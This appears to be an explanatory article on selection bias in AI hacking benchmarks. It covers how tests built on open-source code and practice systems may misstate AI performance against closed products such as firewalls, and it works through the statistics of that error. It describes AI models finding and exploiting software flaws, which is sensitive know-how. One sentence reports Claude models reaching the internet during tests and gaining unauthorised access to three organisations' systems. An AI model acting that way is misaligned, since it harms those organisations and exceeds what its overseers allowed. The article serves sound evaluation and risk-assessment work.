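# Selection bias from testing AI mainly on open code, public data and accessible systems

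## What AI systems are tested on and what the results are used to predict

AI developers, government institutes and academic groups measure what AI systems can do by setting them tasks and counting how many they complete. These tests are called capability evaluations, as distinct from tests of what a system tends to do. Evaluators take most of their tasks from material that outsiders can inspect, such as open-source programs, published datasets, and practice systems that they may lawfully copy and attack. The people who read the results often want to know how an AI system would perform on a company's own code, the software inside a router, or a network that a security team defends. Selection bias is the error that arises when the things tested differ systematically from the things the conclusion is about.

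In ExploitGym, a 2026 test, an AI system receives a program with a known flaw and tries to turn that flaw into a working attack. One of the projects in the test is OpenSSL, an encryption library that many other programs use and whose code anyone can download. A hospital risk manager who reads that a new model did well on the test may want to know how much more likely a break-in through the hospital's firewall has become. The firewall comes from a company such as Fortinet or WatchGuard, which does not publish the device's code. An attacker's AI system would have no source code to read and would have to find a flaw before exploiting it. The result on OpenSSL may still be informative, but using it to predict break-ins through the firewall requires a reason to think it also applies there.

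### Targets, populations and frames

A target is the program, dataset, device or network on which an evaluator tests an AI system. Programmers write software as human-readable source code, and a tool called a compiler translates it into a binary, the machine-readable form in which companies ship most commercial programs. A target is open if anyone can read its source code or contents, and closed if its owner keeps them private. A closed target can still be accessible to outsiders, as when thousands of customers own the same firewall. Any of them can study its binary to try to work out what it does, which security specialists call reverse engineering.

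Survey statistics distinguishes the target population, which is all the targets a conclusion is supposed to cover, from the sampling frame, which is the targets that could have been selected for the test. For the hospital, the target population might be every network appliance in use in hospitals. If a pollster tries to predict an election by ringing only landline numbers, the population is voters but the frame is landline owners, and ringing more landlines will not reach voters who don't have one. Similarly, a test with 1,500 flaws from open-source projects can measure performance on open-source flaws very precisely, but it doesn't measure performance on firewalls.

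Testing AI systems on only some kinds of targets biases predictions about other kinds if the targets differ in ways that change how often the systems succeed. If the systems did equally well on open libraries and closed firewalls, testing them only on open libraries would not cause bias.

### Two meanings of "black-box" and "white-box"

Security testers and AI model auditors use "white-box" and "black-box" differently. In security testing, the attacker has the target's source code in a white-box test, but in a black-box test can only send requests to the running target and observe its responses. Model auditors call a test black-box when they can only send a model text and read its replies, and white-box when they can also inspect its weights, the numbers it learned in training. So if a researcher with an ordinary chatbot account pastes in a library's full source code, a security tester would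 call the test white-box and a model auditor would call it black-box.

Access to the test targets and access to the models vary independently. In late 2026, *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (Spence, Assaderaghi et al., 2026) introduced SRE-Bench, which gives AI systems binaries without source code. The team tested eight models in their public form, with any safeguards against hacking requests switched on. They also tested five models on the same targets in the model companies' internal settings, with those safeguards off and no spending limit.

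From here on, "white-box" and "black-box" refer only to the target. "Model access" means what the evaluator may see and change in the AI system, from only its text replies up to its weights. SRE-Bench is better described as "binary-only" than as "white-box" or "black-box", because the AI system has the binary but not the source code.

### What the benchmarks contain

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems on the same work. *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals* (Yan) surveys the main benchmarks for hacking, including CyberGym, CVE-Bench, Cybench and ExploitGym. Zhang, Ji and colleagues built BountyBench from projects that pay outsiders to report flaws. *CODEREVIEWBENCH* (Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) presents a new programming benchmark and describes the retirement of an older one, SWE-bench Verified.

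| Benchmark | Task for the AI system | Source of the targets | Size | Open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Reproduce a known flaw | Flaws in C and C++ projects that Google's OSS-Fuzz service found | 1,507 tasks from 188 projects | Open |
| BountyBench | Find, exploit or patch flaws | GitHub projects with reward programmes | 25 systems, 40 rewarded flaws | Open |
| CVE-Bench | Attack a live copy of a web application | Critical flaws in the US National Vulnerability Database | 40 flaws | Open |
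| Cybench | Recover a secret string from a deliberately vulnerable system | Four hacking competitions | 40 tasks | Open, but exercises rather than products |
| ExploitGym | Turn a known flaw into a working attack | 161 software projects, Chromium's JavaScript engine, the Linux kernel | 898 flaws | Open |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix reported problems in code | Public GitHub projects | Fixed set, retired in February 2026 | Open |
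| CodeReviewBench | Comment on proposed code changes | Public activity on GitHub | Over 500,000 judged changes, with more every day | Open |
| SRE-Bench | Work out what a binary does | Programs that experts wrote for the test and keep private | 19 programs, 262 binaries | Closed |

Seven of the eight use open targets. The exception, SRE-Bench, uses closed programs, which took more than 5,000 hours of expert work, but none of them is a commercial or in-house product. They average about 17,000 lines of code, and Spence and colleagues acknowledge that large real-world systems have hundreds of thousands or millions.

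Other benchmarks in Yan's survey follow the same pattern. SCONE-Bench supplies the source code of 405 smart contracts, programs that hold money on a blockchain. MHBench tests attacks on whole networks. All 40 are imitations, and ten were modelled by hand on real incidents such as the 2017 breach at the credit bureau Equifax.

Calling the sampling frames "open" also makes them sound broader than they are. CyberGym takes its flaws from OSS-Fuzz, a service that tests open-source programs by feeding them malformed input, and includes only memory errors in C and C++ that an automatic checker can detect. This excludes mistakes in the logic of a login page, for example, which matters for the hospital. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, who track real attacks for Google, report in *Look What You Made Us Patch* (2026) that memory errors made up roughly 35% of the flaws that attackers exploited in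 2025 before a patch was public. In web-facing enterprise appliances, they commonly saw a simpler flaw that lets an attacker slip a command into a field meant for data.

ExploitGym covers 161 ordinary software projects, but 378 of its 898 flaws (42%) come from two pieces of software, Chromium's V8 JavaScript engine and the Linux kernel. CVE-Bench covers web applications, but only free, open-source ones that run on any platform, and only flaws with the top severity rating. BountyBench's projects include LangChain, MLflow, Gradio and vLLM, all tools for building AI software. A high score on any of these benchmarks supports conclusions about the particular kinds of open-source software tested more strongly than conclusions about open source in general.

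CodeReviewBench tests AI tools on code review, the step in which someone checks a proposed change before it enters a program. It collects public changes on which an AI tool has commented, and counts a comment as useful if the developer then acted on it. The paper warns that the scores "should not be extrapolated to enterprise settings", because public activity leaves out companies' stricter review rules and security-sensitive code. Company projects may also differ in programming languages, scale and how developers respond to suggestions.

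They also tried to measure how much this matters. They kept only the changes from projects with several contributors and a human reviewer other than the author, which left 9.3% of the data, and ranked the tools again. The new ranking resembled the old one, with a correlation of at least 0.78. This is decent evidence that a company can use the benchmark to choose between tools, but much weaker evidence about how well the chosen tool will work. Scores on the benchmark's combined measure of accuracy and coverage are nearly 28 percentage points lower for changes of 1,000 lines or more than for changes of at most 50 lines, and all the tools show this drop. A company whose engineers submit larger changes than the public average could therefore see much worse results from every tool, even if the ranking stayed the same. The team say that only a direct comparison on private projects would settle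 the question.

### What people use the results for

Some readers use these results only to choose a product, while others use them to forecast damage. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) describes how central bankers reacted in April 2026 to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that is notably good at finding software flaws. The chair of the US Federal Reserve warned the heads of the largest banks about the model, and the governor of the Bank of England suggested that it could greatly increase cyber risk.

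The bankers were concerned about the systems that banks run, but the independent tests that Mosk cites for the model's strength used different targets. The UK's AI Security Institute tested it on hacking exercises and a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network with no active defenders. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation used ExploitBench, whose 41 flaws, according to Yan, all come from V8. The bankers may still be right, but their warning relied on a judgement about how far these results carry over to banks' systems, which the tests did not measure.

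Owners of closed software do test AI systems on it. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a group of large US firms, including Microsoft, Apple and Cisco, to search their own software and open-source software for flaws. Mosk found that these firms more than doubled the number of vulnerabilities they disclosed, compared with Chinese and Russian technology firms that had no access. This is evidence that the model's ability extends beyond public benchmarks. But Mosk could observe only the flaws that the firms published, not how many programs the model searched without finding any, so the success rate can't be calculated.

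### Where real attacks fall

Two figures often serve to show how much of the real danger lies in closed products. Both are useful, and both need care.

CISA's *Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Catalog* is a public list, kept by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, of flaws that attackers have used. Vals AI's *SRE Bench* (2026), the results page for that benchmark, reports that the list has 1,635 entries and attributes 46.5% of them, about 760, to vendors that do not release source code. Spence and colleagues repeat the percentage. It does not come directly from the catalogue, where each entry names a vendor, a product and a type of weakness, but not whether the source code is open. Somebody had to sort the vendors, and Vals AI does not explain how.

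How Vals AI sorted vendors could change the 46.5% figure a great deal. *Vulnerabilities & Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* (drewcam, 2026), an unofficial tally from May 2026, attributes 370 of the 1,590 entries at that time, or 23%, to Microsoft, which publishes the code of some products but not of Windows. If Vals AI counted Microsoft among the vendors that release no source code, Microsoft makes up about half of the 46.5%. If it did not, the share of entries that concern closed products could approach 70%. If the category includes only vendors that release no source code at all, 46.5% is closer to a lower bound than to an estimate, because vendors that release some code may also have closed products.

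The same flaw can also affect both open and closed products. Beardsley, who used to run the catalogue at CISA, points in *KEVology* to Log4Shell and Heartbleed, flaws in the open-source components Log4j and OpenSSL. Hundreds or thousands of products, including closed ones, contain components like these. Sorting by vendor counts such flaws as open source, even when the victim was running a proprietary appliance. The presence of open-source components in closed products is the best reason for the hospital's risk manager to take the OpenSSL result seriously.

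The catalogue is itself a selected sample. Beardsley lists four conditions for entry: the flaw must have an official identifier and a workable remedy, CISA must have evidence of real exploitation, and the product must matter to US federal civilian interests. What CISA hears about also depends on vendors, some of which share details readily while others hold back for fear of embarrassment. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, combined several such catalogues with other reports of attacks and found 3,758 vulnerabilities with evidence of exploitation as of 3 November 2026, when CISA's list had 1,766. The entries also differ in how much they matter to someone guarding a network. By Beardsley's count in January 2026, only 483 of 1,488 let an attacker in remotely with no login and no mistake by the victim, and the 46.5% figure does not separate these from the rest.

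The other figure concerns zero-days, flaws that attackers exploit before a patch is public. In a Google report, Charrier and colleagues counted 90 of them in 2025 and found that 43, or 48%, affected "enterprise software and appliances." Spence and colleagues cite this as more than 48% and describe the products as proprietary. The Google report does not call them proprietary, and many companies run open-source server software such as Apache Tomcat. The other 47 zero-days are not all in open products, since 39 are in operating systems for computers and phones, a category that includes Windows. The 48% is the share that affected products made for businesses, so the share that affected closed products could be higher or lower.

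The record of real attacks also covers only those that somebody detected and disclosed. Charrier and colleagues attribute 14 of the 90 zero-days to edge devices, the firewalls, routers and similar equipment where a private network meets the internet. They think the true number is higher, because most of these devices cannot run the monitoring software that would reveal an intrusion. Edge devices like the hospital's firewall hardly appear in the benchmarks, and real attacks on them are probably undercounted.

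## Why evaluators choose targets they can inspect

To include a firewall or a hospital's record system in a published test of AI hacking, evaluators need legal permission to test it, an affordable copy that they can restore after each attempt, an automatic check on the answers, enough expertise to understand the findings, a way for others to repeat the test, and freedom to publish. Open-source software meets most of these requirements easily.

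Anthropic's *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) illustrates all six reasons. It describes how a small team spent several weeks using the model to look for unknown flaws in open-source software, with some exploratory work on closed products.

### Permission and cost

Open-source licences let anyone copy, run and alter a program, while commercial licences often forbid reverse engineering. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits unauthorised access to other people's computers, and copyright law restricts breaking digital locks, with an exemption for good-faith security research. Some companies invite testing through bug bounties, which offer rewards and set rules on what outsiders may do. But *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) points out that terms of service often still prohibit researchers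 from analysing a system, as do some bug-bounty terms.

Carlini and colleagues followed the bounty rules for each closed product and worked entirely offline. Legal limits rule out testing other people's live systems and many products whose makers have not invited it. The risk of accidents is another reason to avoid live systems. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had reached the internet during tests and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations.

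Cost matters because a search for flaws takes many attempts. The team ran Mythos Preview about a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for under $20,000 in total. The run that found the most serious flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would find it. Each attempt runs in a container, an isolated environment that holds the program and its source code, and evaluators can start as many containers as they can pay for.

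To do the same with the hospital's firewall, evaluators would have to buy the device or get its software to run without it, and then restore the system after every crash. A whole company network would be harder still. Evaluators can build substitutes, as SRE-Bench did, but this takes a lot of expert time. The targets excluded for these reasons are mainly physical devices, expensive business software and large networks.

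### Automatic checks and expertise

Most of the flaws that Carlini and colleagues describe are memory-safety bugs, in which a program reads or writes memory that it shouldn't. They give four reasons for this focus, roughly in order of priority:

- Developers write critical software, such as operating systems and browsers, in languages like C and C++ that allow these errors.
- Experts have audited this software so often that the easy flaws are gone, which makes finding the remaining ones a good test of ability.
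- Memory errors are particularly easy to verify.
- The team has extensive experience with exploiting them and can therefore validate findings faster.

The importance of the software and the difficulty of the remaining flaws are reasons to care about the results. Easy verification and the team's experience mostly make the testing convenient, and neither is evidence of how often attackers use memory errors. Memory errors made up only about 35% of the zero-days in Google's count for 2025.

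Still, automatic checking makes these targets much more convenient to test. A tool called AddressSanitizer monitors a running program and reports any improper use of memory, so it can serve as an oracle, an automatic check of whether a finding is correct. The team reported 112 Firefox bugs found by an earlier model, Opus 4.6, and all of them were real. Without an oracle, a person has to judge each of the thousands of reports that Mythos Preview produces.

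The oracle filter excludes most other kinds of mistake. According to lecture notes from the New Jersey Institute of Technology, "most bugs in most programs don't manifest as crashes". These include logic bugs, where the program runs normally but breaks one of its own rules, for example by letting in someone who has not logged in. Carlini and colleagues say that Mythos Preview found many logic bugs, including complete login bypasses, but they give no count and say that their near-perfect check does not work for such flaws.

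Even a good oracle can measure something slightly different from what the evaluators want to know. In ExploitGym, the AI system proves that its attack worked by retrieving a secret string. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview retrieved the string in 226 of the 898 tasks. A second AI model reviewed the attempts and classified only 157 as using the flaw that the task was about. The 226 figure may still be the better measure of whether an attacker would get in by any route.

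Evaluators' expertise also limits which targets they choose. Carlini and colleagues write that they are not kernel developers and would be surprised if their explanations of the Linux attacks were right in every detail, although the attacks demonstrably work. Specialists in browsers and operating systems would have even more trouble judging an unusual response from an infusion pump or a payment system. Evaluators therefore leave out targets whose correct behaviour only people in a particular industry understand.

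### Repeating and publishing the results

A result is more convincing if others can check it. To examine the claims about Mythos, the research group Epoch AI gathered about fifteen hacking benchmarks. Cheng and colleagues call for more public benchmarks like ExploitBench, and they sent their own ExploitBench results and transcripts to its academic authors, who verified them. But outsiders can rerun a test only if they can get the target, so requiring reproducibility rules out in-house code and the networks of particular companies. Even a study of compiled code may use open projects. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes security proofs for the compiled code of 123 libraries, all open source.

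The last filter is whether evaluators are free to publish what they find. In April 2026, Carlini and colleagues could not discuss over 99% of the flaws Mythos Preview had found, because nobody had fixed them yet and details would have helped attackers. The team sorts the model's reports, sends the most severe ones to professional reviewers, and only then informs the software's maintainers, who have to write a patch. The standard deadline before disclosure is 90 days, as The Decoder notes, and Anthropic allows up to 45 more. The team had been testing for only about a month, so almost no deadline could have passed. The 99% reflects the early date of the report and the slow pace of human review, and is not a reason to doubt the findings.

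According to a later update reported by CyberScoop, the model flagged 23,019 possible flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers had examined 1,752 of those, and confirmed over 90% as real flaws but just over 62% as high or critical. In April, reviewers had agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 reports. The 62% and 89% figures don't measure quite the same thing, but the larger sample suggests that the model overrates severity more often than the April sample implied.

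The publication filter can also make a model look weaker than it is. Carlini and colleagues say the exploits they were free to discuss were the simplest. For many of the others, they published cryptographic fingerprints, which are short codes computed from the unpublished documents. Once a document comes out, anyone can use its code to confirm that it existed in April. The codes guard against invented findings, but they don't show how many attempts failed.

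### Counts for open targets, examples for closed ones

Anthropic regularly tests its models on about a thousand open-source repositories from OSS-Fuzz. Each model gets one run at each of about 7,000 entry points, and the evaluators grade the worst crash it causes from tier 1, a basic crash, to tier 5, where the attacker takes over the program's execution. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 each caused around 250 to 275 crashes at the two lowest tiers and one at tier 3. Mythos Preview caused 595 at the two lowest tiers, a handful at tiers 3 and 4, and ten at tier 5. It therefore caused a crash at just under 9% of the entry points and a full takeover at about 0.14%.

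Carlini and colleagues also report failures on open targets. After several thousand scans of the Linux kernel, the model had produced no working remote attack, although it could build attacks that required an existing account on the machine.

Success rates depend heavily on which targets are counted. In another experiment, the team gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known Linux flaws and asked it to select the ones that looked exploitable. It chose 40, and more than half of its attempts on these succeeded. Those successes amount to only 21% to 40% of the original list.

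For closed software, the paper gives examples instead of rates. The model reconstructed plausible source code from binaries and used it to find flaws in closed-source browsers and operating systems. The paper lists remote attacks that could take down servers, firmware flaws that gave full control of smartphones, and ways for an ordinary user to gain full control of a desktop computer. Nobody had patched any of these by April. Like Mosk's data, the paper omits the number of unsuccessful searches, so the examples don't show how often the model finds serious flaws.

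The smartphone result matters most for the hospital because a firewall also runs on firmware. It shows that a lack of source code does not rule out such an attack by an AI system, which is a reason for concern. But the risk manager can't use it to estimate how likely an attack on a given firewall is to succeed.

Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (October 2026) describes five complete attacks from a different, unreleased model, on Chrome, Safari, Android, Windows and Linux. These details make the claims about ability much easier to check. But the company chose the five from its successes, so they don't provide the missing success rate either.

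### Testing for flaws that cause no crash

In December 2026 Anthropic tested some of what the oracle filter had left out. Its *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compares four ways of using AI models to find logic bugs. Pogorelec describes the design in *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026). The researchers took 21 logic bugs that developers had already fixed: nine in the database SQLite, eight in the image library image-png, three in the compression tool zstd and one in another compression tool, Brotli. They gave the model the source code from before the fix and let it submit up to 1,000 inputs per run. The model got credit for a bug if any input produced different results in the old and fixed versions, so the fix provided the oracle that logic bugs normally lack.

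Each method had three runs per bug. In the "blind" condition, the model had to work out for itself which rule the program was breaking, while in the "informed" condition the researchers told it the rule. With the model Claude Mythos 5, the methods found the following numbers of bugs:

| Method | Blind | Informed |
|---|---|---|
| Code review: the model reads the code and tests its suspicions | 11 of 21 | 20 of 21 |
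| Informal proofs: the model tries to show that the code is correct | 8 of 21 | 21 of 21 |
| Symbolic execution: a tool analyses the program with unknown values as inputs | 0 of 21 | 13 of 21 |
| Fuzzing: a tool tries large numbers of inputs | 0 of 21 | 1 of 21 |

The count of 13 bugs in the symbolic execution row overstates what that method contributed, because the model found the bugs by reading the source code and the tool confirmed only two of them.

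AI systems can find logic bugs, so a test limited to memory errors misses that ability. The difference between 11 and 20 for code review suggests that much of the difficulty is working out what a program is supposed to do. But with only 21 bugs, the true blind success rate could be anywhere from about 30% to 75%, even if the bugs were a random sample.

Newer models found more of the bugs in blind code review. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one, Opus 4.5 found five and Mythos 5.2 found 15. Antipov (2026), in *Linux, к твоему контролёру есть вопросы*, adds that Opus 5.5 found 13 and that newer models have memorized some of the old bugs, so memorization may explain part of the improvement. This problem only partly affects the 316 further bugs that the models found in old versions of the same projects. Developers already knew about or had fixed 189 of these, and the researchers are reporting the other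 127.

The study loosened the oracle filter but kept the others. All 21 bugs come from open projects with public fixes, and all four projects process data in ways that make a wrong output easy to recognise. None of them manages logins or permissions, which would matter more for the firewall. A separate search of current software included one closed product, macOS, where it found a flaw that let any local user take full control of the computer. Apple has since fixed it. The search also found over a hundred errors in a Linux security component and several dozen in the Rust compiler.

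Logic bugs will probably become more important for tests. Drescher (2026) points out in *How To Fuzz for Logic Bugs?* that attention is shifting to them as memory-safe languages such as Rust spread. If evaluators kept relying on crashes, their tests would cover a shrinking share of the flaws in new software.

### Choosing tasks from records of attacks

Evaluators can also start with what attackers do and then look for suitable tests. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, takes this approach. The team analysed more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, together with databases of past incidents. They then chose seven types of attack, including phishing, malware and zero-day attacks, based on how common and severe each type is and how much AI would help attackers carry it out.

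They then looked for the steps that take attackers the most time and money. Ten security experts at Google estimated how much of each a median-skilled colleague would need to repeat 13 famous attacks, such as the WannaCry ransomware and the Equifax breach, without AI. On average, they estimated that preparing the attack tools would take about 36% of the resources, reconnaissance (gathering information about the victim) 19%, and breaking in through the flaw itself about 10%. The team concluded that existing tests focus heavily on exploiting flaws and often don't cover steps such as reconnaissance and avoiding detection.

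The choice of steps affected the results. Gemini 2.0 Flash, an early 2025 model long since overtaken by newer ones, solved 11 of the 50 tasks. It succeeded on 40% of the tasks about avoiding detection and attribution but only 6% of those about exploiting flaws, so a test with only exploitation tasks would not have shown its strongest area.

Attack records have their own selection bias. The attempts to use AI came from known state-backed groups using Google's Gemini, so the data omit attackers whom Google did not recognise and those who used other companies' models. The 13 cases were unusually damaging. The cost estimates came from two experts for each of seven attacks and one expert for each of the other six, and the team calls such costs subjective. Choosing attacks that AI is likely to help with also makes the sample depend on a prediction.

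The team also used the records only to choose which kinds of skill to test, not to choose the targets. Their examples of real zero-day attacks include one on Fortinet's FortiGate firewalls, which are much like the hospital's. But for the tests they used 50 exercises from Pattern Labs' private library, because an exercise is legal to attack, easy to reset and comes with an oracle. Attack records can correct the mix of skills in a test, but they don't remove the practical obstacles to testing on a real firewall.

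### Releasing test items or keeping them secret

Rodriguez and colleagues chose unpublished exercises so that models could not have seen them in training. SRE-Bench also keeps its programs private. But outsiders then can't examine the tasks to see whether they are sound or resemble the systems people care about.

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues instead that evaluators should by default publish each test item, the test conditions, the model's response and its score, because many faults don't show up in a total score. Its example is a set of 1,000 questions meant to test simple deduction, such as which animal Emily is afraid of. The researchers grouped questions that the same models tended to get right, and found three groups that mostly matched the correct answer: "sheep", "wolf", and "mouse" or "cat". The scores therefore depended partly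 on which animal a model tended to name, and not only on its ability to deduce.

The team built OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models, to show that releases on this scale are feasible. In response to the worry about training data, they argue that a public list of test items helps developers filter those items out and helps outsiders investigate suspected cheating. They also accept compromises such as holding some items back, giving access only to verified researchers, or publishing after a fixed delay.

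How well these compromises work depends on how easily evaluators can replace the test items. Cheng and colleagues released the data for SCONE-bench, the smart-contract test, and in their own update used only 12 attacks reported after the models' training data ended. New attacks on smart contracts keep occurring, so the test can be public and still have fresh material. The programs in SRE-Bench are slow and expensive to replace, and publishing them would use them up, so limiting access to verified researchers suits that test better. Its makers can also describe the size, type and origin of each program without releasing it, so that readers can judge how closely the targets resemble a commercial firewall.

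## How to calculate the size and direction of the error

Suppose that a share c of the target population is closed, and that an AI system succeeds on a share p(open) of the open targets and a share p(closed) of the closed ones. Its success rate on the whole population is an average of the two, weighted by how common each kind of target is:

true rate = (1 − c) × p(open) + c × p(closed)

A test that uses only open targets estimates p(open). Subtracting the true rate from p(open) gives the error:

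error = c × (p(open) − p(closed))

A positive error means the test makes the AI system look more capable than it is across the population. The error is zero if there are no closed targets, or if the system does equally well on open and closed targets. Survey statisticians use the same formula. *Can We Make Official Statistics with Self-Selection Web Surveys?* (Bethlehem, 2009) gives it for online surveys, which leave out people without internet access.

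Excluding even a small group can bias a result if that group differs enough from the rest. Gaia, Sala and Respi (2025), in *Internet Coverage Bias in Web Surveys in Europe*, cite a US study of 542 survey variables in which under 10% of the population was offline. Leaving these people out would still cause errors of up to 9% on several measures, and of at least 5% on more than 100. The size of the error varies from question to question, so a hacking test that uses only open targets could be accurate about one skill and badly wrong about another.

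### A worked example

This example sets c to 0.465, the share of known exploited flaws that Vals AI attributes to vendors that release no source code. This is a share of list entries, not of all software, so it is only a plausible value. The success rates below are invented. The AI system succeeds on 80% of open targets in every row, and its success rate on closed targets varies by row.

| p(closed) | True rate | Error of the open-only test |
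|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.428 | +0.372 |
| 0.30 | 0.5675 | +0.2325 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.8465 | −0.0465 |
| 1 | 0.893 | −0.093 |

If the system succeeds on 30% of closed targets, its true success rate is 0.535 × 0.80 + 0.465 × 0.30 = 0.5675, and the test result of 80% is about 23 percentage points too high. If it succeeds on 90% of closed targets, perhaps because fewer people have checked closed code for flaws, the test result is nearly 5 points too low.

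If a system solves 80% of open targets, the test score can be up to 37 points too high but only 9 points too low. If it solves 10%, the score can be too high by less than 5 points but too low by almost 42. As the share of open targets solved rises, the possible overestimate grows and the possible underestimate shrinks, reaching zero when the system solves them all.

The error also depends on which population the reader cares about. The hospital's risk manager cares about commercial firewalls, which are all closed in this example, so c is 1 and the error is the whole gap between the open and closed success rates. If the system succeeds on 30% of closed targets, the open score is 50 points too high for the hospital.

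The formula assumes that the tested open targets represent all open software, which is doubtful for a benchmark as concentrated as ExploitGym. If the system succeeded on 80% of the tested projects but 70% of all open software, the difference would add 10 points of error. The rest of the error would be 0.465 × (0.70 − 0.30), or 18.6 points, making the total 28.6 points.

### Comparing two models

Comparisons between models are often more reliable than the scores themselves. If two models both score 50 points lower on closed targets, testing only on open targets overstates both scores but gives the right difference between them. If model A leads model B by 10 points on open targets and 46.5% of the population is closed, B is better overall only if it leads by more than 11.5 points on closed targets.

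In *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, Li (2026) calculates such break-even points for benchmarks in other fields, such as product recommendation. Seven of ten widely used benchmarks left out between 20% and 99.97% of the units they were built from. Li could also measure the effect for one of them, WN18RR, which tests how well models predict links between word meanings in the database WordNet. On average, WN18RR leaves out 63% of the possible answers to each question.

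Li trained models on the larger set and scored them with and without the missing answers. Only one of 15 pairs of models changed order. On a scale from 0 to 1, DistMult led ConvE by 0.0057 on the benchmark but trailed it by 0.0104 when the missing answers were included. This reversal did not appear under a second scoring method. The result suggests that rankings can stay mostly the same despite large exclusions, although this is only one benchmark and it doesn't involve hacking.

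### Bounds when nobody has tested the closed targets

If nobody knows anything about p(closed), it could be anywhere from 0 to 1, so the first and last rows of the table give the bounds on the true rate, 0.428 and 0.893. The distance between them is 0.465, which is the share of closed targets. Manski (2026) shows in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* that the width of such bounds always equals the share of outcomes that nobody observed.

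Assumptions can narrow the range:

- If closed targets are no easier than open ones, the true rate is between 0.428 and 0.80.
- If the system also does at least half as well on closed targets as on open ones, the true rate is between 0.614 and 0.80.
- If the system does equally well on both, the true rate is exactly 0.80. Anyone who applies the open score to all software makes this assumption, often without noticing.

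Stronger assumptions make conclusions more precise but less believable. Manski (2003) calls this trade-off the Law of Decreasing Credibility in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*.

Wide bounds can still rule out some claims. A range from 43% to 89%, for example, rules out the claim that the system fails on at least 60% of all targets. It also shows how much of any exact figure comes from assumptions. But it is too wide for a bank to use in deciding how much to spend on security, and an old objection is that bounds like these are too wide to be useful. The statistician William Cochran came to that view about a similar method he had helped propose for surveys with missing answers.

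### Meng's formula for non-random samples

So far the only difference between tested and untested targets has been whether they are open. In practice, evaluators also prefer programs that are cheap to run and easy to check. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives a formula that covers any way of choosing a sample:

sample average − population average = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

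- f is the share of the population in the sample.
- σ (sigma) is the standard deviation of the outcome across the population, which measures how much the targets differ. For a success-or-failure outcome it is at most 0.5, when the true success rate is 50%.
- ρ (rho) is the correlation, across the whole population, between being in the sample and having a high outcome. It is positive if evaluators tend to choose targets on which the AI system succeeds, and close to zero in a large random sample.

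Suppose that evaluators test a tenth of the population, so f = 0.1, and that ρ = 0.1 and σ = 0.5. The square root of 0.9 / 0.1 is 3, so the error is 0.1 × 3 × 0.5 = 0.15, and the test gives 65% when the true success rate is 50%. The simpler formula gives the same error if "closed" is replaced by "untested". For the overall rate to be 50%, the system must succeed on about 48.3% of the untested targets, and 0.9 × (0.65 − 0.483) is about 0.15.

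Even a correlation of 0.1 has a large effect. By Meng's method, this test would be about as accurate as a random sample of 11 targets, even if it covered 100,000 targets, a tenth of the population. Meng's example is the 2016 US presidential election, in which Trump voters were slightly less likely to report their preference to a large survey. The correlation was only about −0.005. With that correlation, answers from 2.3 million people, 1% of eligible voters, would be about as accurate as a random sample of 400.

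Nobody can calculate ρ from the sample alone, because it depends on outcomes for targets outside the sample. Pollsters can calculate it once the votes are counted, but evaluators of AI systems would have to test some of the targets they left out. Until then, they can borrow values of ρ from similar datasets, as Meng suggests, and see how much the conclusion changes.

### Why more open targets don't remove the bias

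Testing more open targets reduces the error that comes from chance, but not the error that comes from leaving out closed targets. Evaluators usually report the error from chance as a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated so that it would contain the true value in 95% of repeated random samples. If an AI system succeeds on 80% of tested open targets, the interval is roughly 72% to 88% with 100 targets, 78% to 82% with 1,500, and 79% to 81% with 10,000. But if the system succeeds on only 30% of closed targets, the true rate for the whole population is still 56.75%, which is outside all three intervals.

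Kawano, Li and Parker (2026) demonstrated this in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, using a set of chatbot conversations. Users had rated every response, so the researchers knew the true average satisfaction. They drew samples in which rejected responses were about twice as likely to appear as others, and analysed them as if they were random. The error persisted as the samples grew, and the 95% intervals contained the true value much less than 95% of the time. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox, in which people become more confident in a wrong answer as they collect more data.

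Adding tasks can also fail to settle which model is better. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) studied tests in which models work through scaffolds, the software that gives them tools and turns their replies into actions. It measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how reliably a benchmark ranks the underlying models. Because each benchmark used only two or three scaffolds, even an infinite number of similar tasks would raise reliability by at most about 0.10. Spreading the same number of tasks over nine different benchmarks would raise it from about 0.44 to 0.75. Testing on more varied open software would help in the same way, but it would not add any closed targets.

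### What NIST recommends

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes two meanings of a score. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on a benchmark's fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is how well it would do on all potential questions similar to those. The team compared ways of estimating both, using 22 models and three common benchmarks.

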